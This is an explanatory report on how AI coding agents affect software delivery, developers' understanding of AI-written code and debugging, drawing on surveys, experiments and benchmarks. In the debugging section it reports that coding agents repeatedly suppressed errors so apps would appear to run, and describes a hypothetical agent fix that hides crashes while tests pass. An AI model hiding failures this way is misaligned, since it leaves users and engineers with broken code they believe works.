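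One likely reason is that the software in Undo's sample is complex and mission-critical. A change to a trading platform may need a specialist's review, a long series of tests and a compliance check, so coding probably takes a smaller share of the total time than it does for a phone app. Companies may also agree on release dates with their customers months ahead, in which case faster work lets them include more in each release but doesn't shorten the release cycle.

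Some evidence supports this explanation. At the company that doubled its output, AI helped much less in older repositories. CircleCI found that the time to recover from failed runs rose most in industries with larger and more complex workflows, including financial services. Company size alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since companies with at least 1,000 employees fixed failures on the main branch in about 47 minutes, while those with 21 to 50 employees took nearly three hours.

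The two results may also conflict less than they appear to, because one is an average and the other is a share of companies. If a fifth of companies released 2.5 times as often and the rest stayed level, releases would rise by 30% on average while 80% of leaders correctly reported no gain. CircleCI's data is similarly lopsided, with a large average increase but a tiny one for the median team. Nobody has measured releases before and after AI at companies like those in Undo's survey, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from complex code and how much from a few companies making most of the gains.

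### Automating review and testing

A review bottleneck may not be permanent, because AI can review code too. In the earlier example, 60 changes arrive each week and reviewers can clear 50. If an automated reviewer could safely approve 15 of the simple ones, people would have only 45 to review, and the backlog would shrink.

At the company that doubled its output, the revert rate did not rise as automated review replaced some of the human review, which is the best evidence that this can work. Meta's system for picking out low-risk changes also suggests that software can identify code that needs less human attention. Gill told Kerner that most of CodeRabbit's own low-risk changes go out without human review, and that engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review lose that freedom until their record improves.

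Most organizations have not gone that far. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations relied on coding agents to review code those agents had written, but 74% said a person always or usually checked what an AI reviewer flagged. These checks use up some of the time saved. Using one agent for both jobs is also risky, because an agent that misunderstood the requirement when it wrote the code may make the same mistake when it reviews it.

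Demirer and colleagues found signs that agents already help with more than writing code. Interactive agents produced much larger gains in files, commits and pull requests than their model, fitted to autocomplete data, predicted. They expect the gap between coding and releases to narrow as AI takes on later stages. In Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer suggests that companies could meanwhile form smaller teams and move resources to merging, releasing and maintaining software.

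Faster coding can shift the bottleneck to other work, even for a team with ready access to strong agents. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slowed the team any more, but verification, review and security now did. According to the O'Reilly essay, the team has AI check style and look for bugs first, and sends code that affects security or legal risk to human experts.

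Testing could be automated further. Pogorelec reports that JetBrains found 48.8% of organizations used AI for at least one task connected with CI, but only 8% ran AI steps inside a build or test. CircleCI recommends that agents run small checks before submitting their work, so they can fix mistakes before the code joins anyone's queue. It says its own product runs these checks in under 30 seconds, compared with about five minutes for a full run. CircleCI also reports that the 20 organizations with the most main-branch runs increased them by 72% in a year while needing fewer test runs per merge. Such growth is possible, but CircleCI chose these organizations for their high output, so a typical company may not be able to match it.

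## Do developers understand AI-written code less well?

Small experiments suggest that developers understand code less well when AI wrote it for them, especially if they accept it without asking questions. But developers who are new to a program seem to find AI-assisted code about as easy to extend as other code. Both results are relevant to Undo's survey, in which leaders estimated that 35% of AI-generated code goes live before their teams fully understand it.

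### What it means to understand a program

In his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers mainly produce a "theory" of the program, and that the code is secondary. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the real-world task it serves and why each part is the way it is. They can also work out how to change the program when the task changes.

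In the earlier trading firm example, any programmer could see from the code that the rounding routine rounds half a cent to the nearest even cent. The code might not show that an exchange's rules require this rounding, or that a settlement program relies on it every night. An engineer who knows only what the routine does could change it, pass every test and break the settlement program.

Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. A second team had to extend it, with the code, full documentation and advice from the original team. They still repeatedly proposed patches that ignored features already in the design and would have ruined its simplicity. The original team spotted these mistakes at once. Naur concluded that documents can't fully pass on a theory, and that a program in effect dies when the team that holds its theory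 breaks up. The essay is based on a few cases and has no measurements, but it described the survey's problem four decades before coding agents.

Developers spend much of their time acquiring this knowledge. In *Measuring Program Comprehension*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018) recorded 78 professional developers at two Chinese outsourcing companies for up to two weeks each, a total of 3,148 working hours. Their software logged activity in every application, and they used signs such as a mouse drifting over code to infer when a developer was trying to understand something. The developers spent about 58% of their time on comprehension. The share was higher on products already in use than on new ones, and higher for junior developers than for senior ones.

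The recorded time excludes meetings and breaks and averages only about 20 hours a week per developer, so the 58% spent on comprehension is roughly 12 hours. Those hours include some debugging, because Xia and colleagues counted inspecting a paused program as comprehension. If AI made code a quarter slower to understand, a developer who spends 12 hours a week on comprehension would lose three of them.

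### Comprehension debt and technical debt

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor behind technical debt in 1992, when he compared shipping immature code to borrowing money. Researchers and engineers have since extended the metaphor to what people know. In 2025 Kosmyna and colleagues used "cognitive debt" in describing people who wrote essays with ChatGPT and felt less ownership of them. In a February 2026 blog post, the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey used the term to mean the erosion of a programming team's shared understanding of its system. A month later, *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) defined its title term as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any person really understands.

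*Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) studied 621 diaries that students kept during team projects. Some students had added AI-written code without knowing why it worked, and got stuck when they had to change it. By July, Undo's Mark Williamson was also warning of comprehension debt, in an interview for *AI ate the easy bugs. Undo's CTO isn't worried* (Deslandes, 2026).

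The definitions differ in a way that affects measurement. Osmani compares what people understand with all the code that exists. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis et al., 2026) compares it with what a team needs to understand for its present and future work. A payroll module that has run untouched for ten years, and that nobody understands or plans to change, counts as debt under the first definition but hardly under the second. The second is more useful to a manager but harder to apply, because nobody knows in advance which module will fail.

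Technical debt is a property of the code, while comprehension debt depends on what people know. An engineer who writes a tangled routine in a hurry may still understand it, and an agent may write a tidy, well-tested routine that nobody on the team can explain. Osmani considers the agent's routine more dangerous because nothing looks wrong. He cites Storey's example of a student team that by week seven could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. Nobody on the team could explain their design choices.

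Each kind of debt can also add to the other. Complicated code, like the code that built up in the Cursor projects, takes longer to understand. People who don't understand code tend to patch it badly, as the second compiler team did.

### What the 35% could mean

There is no standard test of whether a team "fully" understands its code, so each leader had to decide what that meant. If an agent writes 100 changes, the engineers responsible might be able to explain what 90 of them do and why 65 work the way they do, but predict what would break for only 40. Their manager could truthfully report that the team doesn't fully understand 10%, 35% or 60% of the code.

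The answer also depends on whose understanding counts, because one engineer may know a change well while the rest of the team has never seen it. The survey's published results don't include a comparable estimate for human-written code, so the 35% isn't enough to conclude that developers understand AI-written code less well.

The coding-tool company Augment Code asked leaders whether they were worried, a vaguer question but an easier one to answer. In Perneti and Webb (2026), *The State of AI-Native Engineering in 2026*, 119 of 218 leaders (55%) said they were concerned or very concerned about people losing a shared understanding of how the codebase was changing. Another 63 were slightly concerned, which would bring the total to 83%, and nine were not concerned. The survey had 219 respondents, but one apparently skipped this question.

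Augment Code recruited these leaders through professional networks, events and people who contacted it, and says the sample leans toward AI enthusiasts. Most led teams of 50 or fewer, whereas Undo's leaders came from large companies, so the worry isn't limited to people with huge old systems. The survey recorded that worry but didn't measure how well developers understand the code, and the report ends with an ad for Augment Code's product for managing agents.

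The same leaders estimated that AI generates 48% of their code. If that were also true at the companies in Undo's survey, the 35% would be about 17% of all new code.

### Learning a library with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested understanding directly in an experiment reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They gave a randomly chosen half an AI chat assistant, and everyone could search the web. The participants had up to 35 minutes for two short programming tasks and then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

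The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary by Anthropic, where the researchers did the work. The paper itself reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 100 trials if AI had no effect. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

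The widest gap was on debugging questions, which asked participants to find and diagnose errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because participants without AI got more practice. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to solve them, while the typical participant with AI ran into one.

The averages hide large differences in how people used the assistant. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted most of the AI group into six styles:

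| What participants did with the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
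| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI. This fits the argument in *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) that how often people use AI is a poor guide to how much comprehension debt they build up.

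But the participants chose their own styles, so those who asked more questions may have been more capable or more curious programmers who might have scored well without AI too. Some rows also contain only two or three people. The trial is good evidence that access to AI lowered the average score, but only suggestive evidence that asking questions prevents the loss.

The quiz tested what participants had learned about a library, which is only part of understanding a program, and they took it straight after the programming tasks. They received a flat fee for a session of about an hour, including the quiz, and were told to do the tasks fast, so they had less reason to learn the library than an engineer who will use it for years. Of the 52 participants, 29 had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. The group without AI scored higher at every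 level of experience. Anthropic sells coding agents, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

### Finding faults in one's own code

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) studied a situation closer to that of an engineer whose code has broken. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with an AI chat assistant, and both pieces had to pass the researchers' tests. For a third task, participants read only the description.

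The researchers then planted faults in the code, for example by turning a plus into a minus, and asked the participants to find them. There were four faults in each piece of code a participant had produced and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. The researchers had not mentioned this stage beforehand, so nobody had studied the code in preparation.

| Code | Faults found | Average time spent looking |
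|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant alone | 88.5% | 2 minutes 3 seconds |
| Produced by the participant with AI | 80% | 2 minutes 33 seconds |
| Unfamiliar | 66.9% | 4 minutes 8 seconds |

Participants therefore knew AI-assisted code less well than their own but better than a stranger's. Memory was part of the reason. They said they found 59% of the faults in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. Participants who copied more of the AI's code, or pasted in more of the task description instead of writing their own prompts, took longer to find each fault.

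The extra search time was small next to the time saved writing the code. Writing it took about 25 minutes alone and 14 and a half with AI, so at an extra 30 seconds per search, a developer would have to search the code about 20 times to use up the saving. This ignores the faults developers missed, which in a live system could take up far more than ten minutes. Each piece of code was also a single short method that the developer had written within the hour. Oertel and colleagues suggest that the debt is less pronounced for small tasks, but they didn't test large ones.

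The participants' own ratings also help in judging the 35%. Before the search, 33 of them rated their understanding of both pieces of code, and 18 gave both the same score. Higher ratings went with faster searches, so people have some sense of what they understand. But if more than half notice no difference in their understanding of code they have just produced, a manager's estimate for a whole team's code must be very rough.

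Both experiments used chat assistants, which require a person to write prompts and fit the answers into a program. A coding agent leaves the person less of that work. Oertel and colleagues describe a study of 54 students by Balepur and colleagues. Students who built a website with an agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. Oertel and colleagues also cite a study of 21 developers that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. With samples this small, some disagreement is likely by chance.

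### Extending someone else's code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested people who had never seen the code before. The trial began in late 2024 and had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 of them added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. This phase wasn't randomized, because the researchers put only people who preferred working with AI in the AI group. The AI group's median time was 30.7% shorter.

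In the second phase, 75 new developers each had to extend the feature in one of these finished programs without using AI. By random assignment, 40 received a program written with AI and 35 received one written without it.

Developers working on AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and the others took 173. The 37-minute difference could easily be chance, because the 95% interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Both groups' tests covered a median of 70% of the code. On a scale from 1 to 10 for how easy the code is to maintain, the programs that began with AI averaged 8.49 and the others 8.44. The two groups also felt about equally productive.

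The trial may have missed a real difference in how easy the two kinds of code are to work on. The researchers planned for 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. About half of all participants took breaks, so the researchers relied on many people's own estimates of their time. Relative to 173 minutes, the interval is consistent with AI-assisted code being anywhere from 52% faster to 22% slower to extend. The trial makes a large disadvantage for AI-assisted code unlikely, at least for small programs written before agents were common.

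These results are compatible with the other two experiments because they concern different people. Shen and Tamkin tested what programmers had learned from doing the work, and Oertel and colleagues tested how well people knew code they had produced. Borg and colleagues tested how easily a newcomer could pick up the code. In Naur's terms, every developer in the second phase of their trial began without a theory of the program, whichever version they received. If the first developer had used AI and never formed a theory, the trial couldn't have detected the loss, because code can be readable even if its author learned little from producing it.

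For a company, the difference depends on who has to repair the code. An author who used AI may start with less knowledge of the code than one who didn't. If everyone who worked on it has left, AI-written and human-written code may be equally hard for someone new to understand. With AI-written code, the company mainly loses someone to ask. In Maestro's *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026), a podcast episode, Sylvain Kalache of the incident-software company Rootly describes how engineers look up who wrote a failing piece of code and bring that person in to help. The records still list a name, but that person may only have prompted an AI.

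### Code that nobody understood before AI

Large companies have long depended on code that nobody understands. Williamson told Deslandes that Undo's customers have code from 20 or 30 years ago that works until someone makes an apparently safe change. Often no one left at the company understands it. Undo built its business on this problem, so the lack of understanding behind the survey's 35% figure can't be entirely new.

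Old code has usually worked for years, though, and teams can avoid changing it. New code hasn't been tested by long use, and engineers are likely to change it again soon. Agents may also change the old code. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026), a proposal for monitoring agents, warns that they may remove an odd-looking delay or a seemingly redundant check without knowing that it prevents a rare failure. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens, and any engineer who doesn't know a program's history could make the same mistake.

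One could similarly reply that reviewers never understood every line of their colleagues' code. The experiment by Oertel and colleagues supports this, since participants missed a third of the faults in unfamiliar code, even though it was short and they knew it contained faults. An ordinary reviewer reads a longer change without knowing whether it contains faults. At the company that doubled its output, people left written comments on only about 39% of pull requests before the increase.

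But a reviewer used to be the second person to know the code, after its author. The experiment's figures give a rough idea of what that second person is worth. If the author and reviewer miss faults independently, the share that both miss is:

- **Author working alone:** 0.115 × 0.331 ≈ 4%
- **Author using an AI chat:** 0.20 × 0.331 ≈ 7%
- **Agent as author, with only the reviewer reading the code:** 33%

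People tend to miss the same difficult faults, so the first two figures are probably too low. The calculation also leaves out testing and any checks by the agent. Still, going from two readers to one makes much more difference than going from writing code alone to writing it with a chat assistant. Reviewers' partial understanding did less harm when an author also knew the code.

Interviews suggest that some teams now knowingly accept code that none of their developers understand. Developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described running AI-written code, keeping it if it worked and putting off understanding it. Some then asked an agent to fix the bugs because nobody on the team could follow the code.

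### Explanations on demand

A more hopeful reply is that engineers don't need to remember code if an agent can explain it whenever they ask. The trial by Shen and Tamkin gives this some support, since the five people who combined AI-written code with explanations or follow-up questions scored well. Special tools may help too. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou and colleagues (2026) built a map of the code that agents produce. Oertel and colleagues report that it shifted 16 developers' understanding toward how the parts of a project fit together.

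An AI's explanation helps only if someone asks for it and it is correct. Ten of the participants Oertel and colleagues interviewed admitted to checking the AI's code only superficially. Agents can also give false explanations, and 93% of the leaders Undo surveyed had seen an AI hallucination lead to a wrong diagnosis.

An agent is also likely to be better at explaining what code does than why it was written that way. It can read the rounding routine, describe what it does and search the codebase for programs that use it. It can't recover a reason that nobody wrote down, such as an exchange's rule that a product manager mentioned in a meeting. A team that keeps its instructions to agents, along with the reasons for them, would give a later agent much more information. Naur would have doubted that such records could replace a person's theory, but he was writing in 1985, when no machine could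 read a million lines of code and answer questions about them.

Programmers already accept not understanding some of the code they run. A speaker quoted by InfoQ points out that few people still write assembly, the low-level code that compilers produce. Programmers can ignore it because a compiler follows precise rules and almost always preserves the meaning of the source code. A request to an agent in ordinary English leaves out many details that the agent has to fill in. Until agents do that as reliably as compilers translate code, someone will sometimes need to find out what they chose.

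### Losing practice with incidents

Engineers also learn how a system works by repairing it. If AI handles the routine incidents, they may know less when a difficult one occurs. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation leaves people with the hardest cases and takes away the practice that would prepare them.

Suppose the trading firm has 20 incidents a month and eight engineers who take turns responding, so each handles 2.5 a month on average. If an agent resolves 16 of the 20, each engineer handles one every two months, usually a hard one. Great Circle (2026) adds that an engineer who worked on a service last week might notice something odd about it today, but loses this advantage when an AI did last week's work. PagerDuty, which sells incident-response software, also expects engineers to lose the easy incidents that keep them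 familiar with a system.

These arguments draw on experience and don't include measurements of how engineers perform. The closest experimental evidence is from Shen and Tamkin, whose participants did worst on the quiz when they had repeatedly asked AI to debug or check their code. That group had four people, and they were learning a new library, which is very different from experienced staff forgetting a system they know.

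*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for practicing competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. It measured how strongly their practice records showed a pattern that might indicate they were using AI in place of practice. Most users who showed the pattern more strongly improved more slowly, but those on the rosters of elite competitions did not. The study can't establish that AI caused the slower progress, and solving contest problems differs from handling outages. But the results are consistent with the view that the harm comes from letting AI replace practice. If so, a company could partly offset it by having engineers work through some routine incidents themselves.

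## Why is AI-written code hard to debug, and can agents do it themselves?

AI-written code often keeps running after something has gone wrong, which hides the fault and makes its cause harder to find. Coding agents can find many causes themselves. In short programs, the best models find nearly every fault just by reading the code. Agents from early 2026 failed about two-thirds of the time on hard bugs in large systems, and about half the time when they also had information about what the program had done.

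### The steps of debugging

Engineers usually debug in five steps:

1. Reproduce the failure, by finding conditions that make it happen again.
2. Locate it, by finding where in the program the behavior goes visibly wrong.
3. Trace it to its root cause, which may be in a different file or a different program.
4. Fix the root cause.
5. Check that the failure has gone and that the fix breaks nothing else.

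At the trading firm, the stalled queue was easy to locate, and the hard part was tracing it to the rounding routine.

When a failure is rare, reproducing it and checking the fix can take the most time. Suppose a program crashes in one run out of 1,000. An engineer would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the crash at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Checking the fix also takes many runs, because even if the fix did nothing, there would be a 37% chance that 1,000 runs would all finish without a crash (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

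### Faults that stay hidden

Columbia DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 apps with five AI coding tools, including Claude, Cursor and Replit, in tests that ran until November 2025. It sorted the hundreds of failures it saw into nine patterns:

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Layout that doesn't match the request | A calendar lists its days in one vertical line instead of a grid |
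| Losing track of the app's current state | A to-do list ends up in the wrong order after the user drags a task |
| Wrong business rules | A 10% discount meant for whole orders over $40 applies only to single items over $40 |
| Mistakes with data | The code looks up a ticket with the wrong one of its two ID numbers |
| Failed connections to other services | The app uses a made-up access key, then shows a stock answer when the call fails |
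| Security holes | Ordinary users get answers drawn from a private codebase |
| Repeated code | Two functions each contain their own copy of the same setup code |
| Losing track of the codebase | The agent writes an algorithm from scratch instead of using an existing library |
| Suppressed errors | A request fails, but the user sees only a "Generating…" message that never ends |

Suppressed errors make a failure harder to notice and locate. When a program stops at the faulty line, an engineer has a place to start. But if the trading firm's price feed fails and the code uses yesterday's prices without reporting an error, nothing crashes, and the first sign of trouble may be a customer's complaint days later. DAPLab found that agents repeatedly suppressed errors so that the app would run.

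Other patterns cause trouble at later steps. Code that applies the wrong business rule can look correct, so an engineer must know the right rule to trace the fault. If the same code appears in two places, an engineer may fix one copy and leave the other broken. An agent that loses track of a large codebase may break one thing while fixing another. Sawers's *What 1,281 agent runs reveal about coding agent failure in large codebases* reports on tests by Sourcegraph, which sells code search tools. The agents in these tests often made changes that were correct in one place but left the rest of the system inconsistent, with no visible sign of a problem.

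*AI-Generated Code Issues* (Bavota, 2026) gives a much longer list of 87 types of quality issue, including problems other than wrong results. The researchers searched GitHub for commits whose messages attributed the problem they fixed to AI-generated code, then checked the 914 matches by hand to remove false ones. They also studied 299 conversations between developers and AI tools and interviewed 20 people who use such tools.

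Neither list measures whether these faults are more common in AI-written code than in human-written code. The taxonomy starts from problems that developers had already blamed on AI, and DAPLab did not build the same apps by hand. A search of human-written code would also find many cases of copied code, misread business rules and suppressed errors.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares code from people and from AI models by running automatic checkers on both. In Python, more than 56% of the findings in human code concerned the interfaces between parts of a program. In the AI models' code, the most common type of finding concerned how values are assigned, above all inputs that a function accepts but never uses. An unused input is usually just clutter, though it can mean that the code fails to use something it should. The checkers count warnings rather than failures,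 so the comparison shows that the two kinds of code have different flaws, but not which is harder to debug.

Debugging isn't practitioners' most common complaint either. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) sorted their concerns into themes and counted 23 cases of code that overlooked the project's requirements, 20 of incorrect or invented code, and seven of difficulty debugging. However, these themes overlap, because code that overlooks a requirement is likely to need debugging later.

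### Why an agent can blame the wrong code

Suppose the trading firm's program keeps each open order in its own block of memory. When a customer cancels an order, the program releases the block so it can hold other data. But a reporting routine still has the block's address. The program puts a new price quote in the block, and the reporting routine then writes "cancelled" to the old address, which damages the quote. Ten minutes later the pricing routine reads the quote and crashes.

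Engineers call this a use-after-free bug, because the program uses memory after freeing it. The crash happens in the pricing routine, which contains no mistake. Several explanations would fit the source code:

- The pricing routine can't handle an unusual quote.
- The exchange sent bad data.
- Two parts of the program changed the quote at the same moment.
- Some other routine wrote to memory that the program had released.

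Suppose an agent correctly judges the first explanation to be the most likely, at 40%. If it has to name one cause, it will be wrong 60% of the time, however well it reasons, because the source code doesn't determine which explanation is true. That may help explain why 93% of the leaders Undo surveyed had seen an AI hallucination lead to a wrong diagnosis.

A fix based on a wrong diagnosis can appear to work. If the agent changes the pricing routine to skip any damaged quote, the crashes stop and the tests pass. But the reporting routine keeps damaging other data, and the next failure may happen somewhere else.

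Agents sometimes don't look for evidence even when they have the tools to find it. In *Pdb or Not to Be*, Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026) gave agents a debugger that can pause a program and inspect it. In early runs, some agents edited the code without ever inspecting the running program. When tests failed, they made more edits the same way until they ran out of budget. The researchers had to block editing until an agent had used the debugger at least once.

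### Recording a run and searching it backwards

Time travel debugging replaces some of this guesswork with a recording. A program that receives exactly the same inputs and events will do the same thing, so the recorder only has to save what can vary between runs, rather than every step. This includes what users typed, network messages, clock readings, and the order in which parallel tasks took turns. Replaying the program with the saved values repeats the original run, including the failure.

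An engineer at the trading firm could open the recording at the crash and search backwards for the last change to the damaged quote, which would lead to the reporting routine. A second backwards search, for when the program freed that memory, would lead to the code that cancels orders. Those two searches rule out the other explanations, and an agent can run them as well as a person can.

The recording also makes a rare failure easier to reproduce, because the program has to fail only once while the recorder is on. Catching a one-in-1,000 crash may still take 3,000 runs, but the engineer can then replay it as often as necessary. A recording is less useful for checking a fix because it repeats what the old code did, so the team still has to run the new code and see whether it fails.

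Recording slows the program, because the recorder has to intercept every event it saves, and the files can grow large on a busy system. The delay may be too great for a trading platform to record all day, so a firm might record only during tests or after the first failure. The slowdown can also change the order of events, which may make a timing bug stop happening. Because a recording can reproduce what was in memory, it may expose customers' data or passwords.

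A recording can't fully explain every failure. If the cause is on another machine, a recording of one program contains only the messages the program received from that machine. A recording also doesn't show what the program should have done. In the earlier rounding example, it would include every calculation but not the exchange's rule about half cents.

### Undo's test on a real crash

Undo's *AI Can Debug Complex Systems* describes a test on a real use-after-free bug in GDB, a large open-source debugger written in C and C++. Undo recorded GDB crashing, gave the recording to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and asked, "Why did GDB crash?" Both found the root cause on the first attempt, and their explanations matched the eventual fix.

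Undo then tested the agents without the recording. In one version, the agents could change GDB, add logging, and compile and run it. Claude Code needed four attempts, and Codex spent a long time reaching a wrong answer. In another version, the agents could only read the source code, but Undo told them the exact sequence of operations that had caused the crash. Both agents first gave wrong and very similar explanations, but they were sometimes right when Undo repeated this version.

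Undo gives these costs for Claude Code:

| What Claude Code had | Result | AI cost |
|---|---|---|
| A recording of the crash | Correct on the first attempt | $1.21 |
| The ability to change and run GDB, first attempt | A makeshift workaround and no explanation of the bug | $2.05 |
| The ability to change and run GDB, fourth attempt | Correct, after hints from a tester who knew the answer | $7.96 |
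| The source code and the steps that caused the crash | Wrong | $0.39 |

This is a vendor's test of a single bug, of a kind that suits its product. It is good evidence that agents can use a recording to find a difficult root cause, but it doesn't show how often they need one to do so. Undo's comparison also omits a common alternative. Engineers can build a C++ program with a memory checker, such as the free tool AddressSanitizer, which stops the program the first time it uses released memory. If the crash can be reproduced, a checker might have given the agents most of the information they needed.

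The costs cover only the use of the AI model, not Undo's license or the work of making the recording. Reading the source code was also the cheapest approach. Three attempts would cost $1.17, slightly less than the one attempt with a recording. If a third of those attempts were right, the average AI cost of reaching a correct answer would be about the same as with the recording. But an engineer would have to work out which answer was correct, and at most companies an hour of that work costs far more than the AI.

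### Independent tests on known bugs

Researchers have since tested agents on many more bugs, and the results depend heavily on the size of the program. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, put 610 single-line faults into 144 short Python programs. They also rewrote the programs without changing what the code did, partly so that the models couldn't rely on having seen it before. Three recent models, Sol 6.1, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8, had to name the faulty line.

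The models found between 96.7% and 99.9% of the faults in the rewritten programs by reading the source code alone. When the researchers encouraged them to run and debug the programs, Luna 6 gained 2.1 percentage points and Qwen 3.8 gained 1.3, while Sol 6.1 stayed at 99.9%. The extra work used 15 to 27 times as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. When the tools were optional, the agents opened the interactive debugger in no more than about 6% of runs. They more often just ran the program, which gave them most of the benefit.

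The conditions were easy, because the original programs typically had between eight and 19 lines and each agent was given a precise description of what the program should do and told there was exactly one fault. An engineer at a bank has none of those advantages. But models from a few years ago did badly even on code this short, so the result shows how quickly this part of debugging has become routine for AI.

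Magnuson and colleagues used larger programs, with 500 tasks based on real problem reports from Python projects. They compared an agent that had only a debugger with one that had only a shell, a tool for running any command. They ran each version three times with two open-weight models:

| Model | Shell only | Debugger only |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56.7% of tasks solved | 49.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.7% | 40.3% |

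Giving agents the debugger as well as the shell didn't help either. Agents solved some tasks with the debugger that they didn't solve with the shell, but most of this difference came from luck, because an agent solves slightly different tasks each time it runs. Two attempts with the shell solved more tasks than one attempt with the shell and one with the debugger.

That result is evidence against the idea that agents mainly need a better debugger, but it is only weak evidence against time travel debugging, because the debugger in the study works only forwards. The models may also have had far more practice with shells than with debuggers in training. Magnuson and colleagues point out that the benchmark may contain too few of the long-running failures for which engineers most need to inspect a program's state. An agent can reproduce most of the benchmark's bugs at will, so it can get the information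 it needs by adding print statements and rerunning the code.

*DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 60 past bugs for which that approach works badly. The bugs come from 13 open-source distributed systems, in which several programs, often on different machines, work together by exchanging messages. They often depend on the exact order of events, such as whether a reply arrives before or after a time limit, and there are too many possible orders for an agent to try them all.

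Each of ten models tried to fix every bug twice. The first time, it had the code and a description of the symptom. The second time, it also had short notes that might include logs, crash reports, failing test output or suspicious places in the code. A hidden test decided whether the fix worked. These are some of the results for the 31 hardest bugs:

| Model | Fixed without notes | Fixed with notes |
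|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.6% | 64.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 41.9% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.9% | 58.1% |
| GLM 4.7 | 9.7% | 48.4% |
| GPT OSS | 6.5% | 29.0% |
| Average of all ten | 31.0% | 50.0% |

All ten models did better with the notes. The improvement was smaller for the 14 easiest bugs, where the average rose from 67.9% to 77.1%. Those bugs involve only one program, and models could often diagnose them from the symptom.

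This is the best independent support for Undo's argument, and it allows a rough test of Law's claim that runtime context "makes Sonnet work like Opus". Sonnet with notes fixed 18 of the 31 bugs, while Opus without notes fixed 16, and Sonnet cost about half as much. The two-bug difference could easily be chance, but Sonnet with notes was at least in the same range. However, Opus also improved with notes, fixing 20 bugs.

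Unlike Undo's recordings, the notes mix information about what a program did with pointers to relevant code, and Yan and colleagues did not test the two separately. An AI agent prepared the notes for bugs that engineers had already solved, so the selection of information may be better than anything a team would have during an outage. The agents trying to fix the bugs had at most 30 minutes and $5 for each one, and might have fixed more with a larger budget.

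Accurate information can mislead an agent too. Across the 310 pairs of attempts on the hardest bugs, the notes turned 72 failures into successes and 13 successes into failures. For one bug in the database Kvrocks, the notes correctly reported that a test had failed because disk use exceeded 512 megabytes. Kvrocks also has a log with a default limit of 512 megabytes, so Claude Opus 4.6 took the matching numbers for a clue and spent 45 of its 205 steps reading the storage code. The real cause was a stuck task that copies data to other machines.

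Yan and colleagues attribute this to the number of causal steps between what the agent observes and the faulty code. The more steps there are, the more likely the agent is to settle on the wrong part of the system. A full recording should help, because an agent can follow those steps back one at a time, but nobody has tested recordings on these bugs. In the Kvrocks case, the agent would also need to know that the disk was filling up because something had failed to happen, and a missing event is harder to search for than a bad value.

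### Agents in real outages

Companies are already using agents to diagnose failures, without waiting for better evidence that they can. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a Splunk survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries. Of these, 62% frequently rely on agents to work out why a system broke, but 56% have no way to measure the quality of the agents' output. Splunk sells software for monitoring systems, so it has a commercial interest in this finding.

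A large majority said agents helped them spot problems sooner, and many said they recovered faster, but 14% said recovery had become slower. One likely reason is the time engineers spend checking an agent's reasoning, which the survey calls a "verification tax". Respondents were also more willing to let agents look for root causes than write new code, and about a quarter never had them write any. That division of work is sensible if someone checks the diagnosis before acting on it.

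A team could measure an agent's accuracy by recording its first diagnosis of each incident and comparing it with the cause that engineers later confirm. The trading firm, with its 20 incidents a month, would take two and a half months to collect 50. If the agent was right in 40 of them, its measured accuracy would be 80%, plus or minus about 11 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a useful agent from a very poor one.

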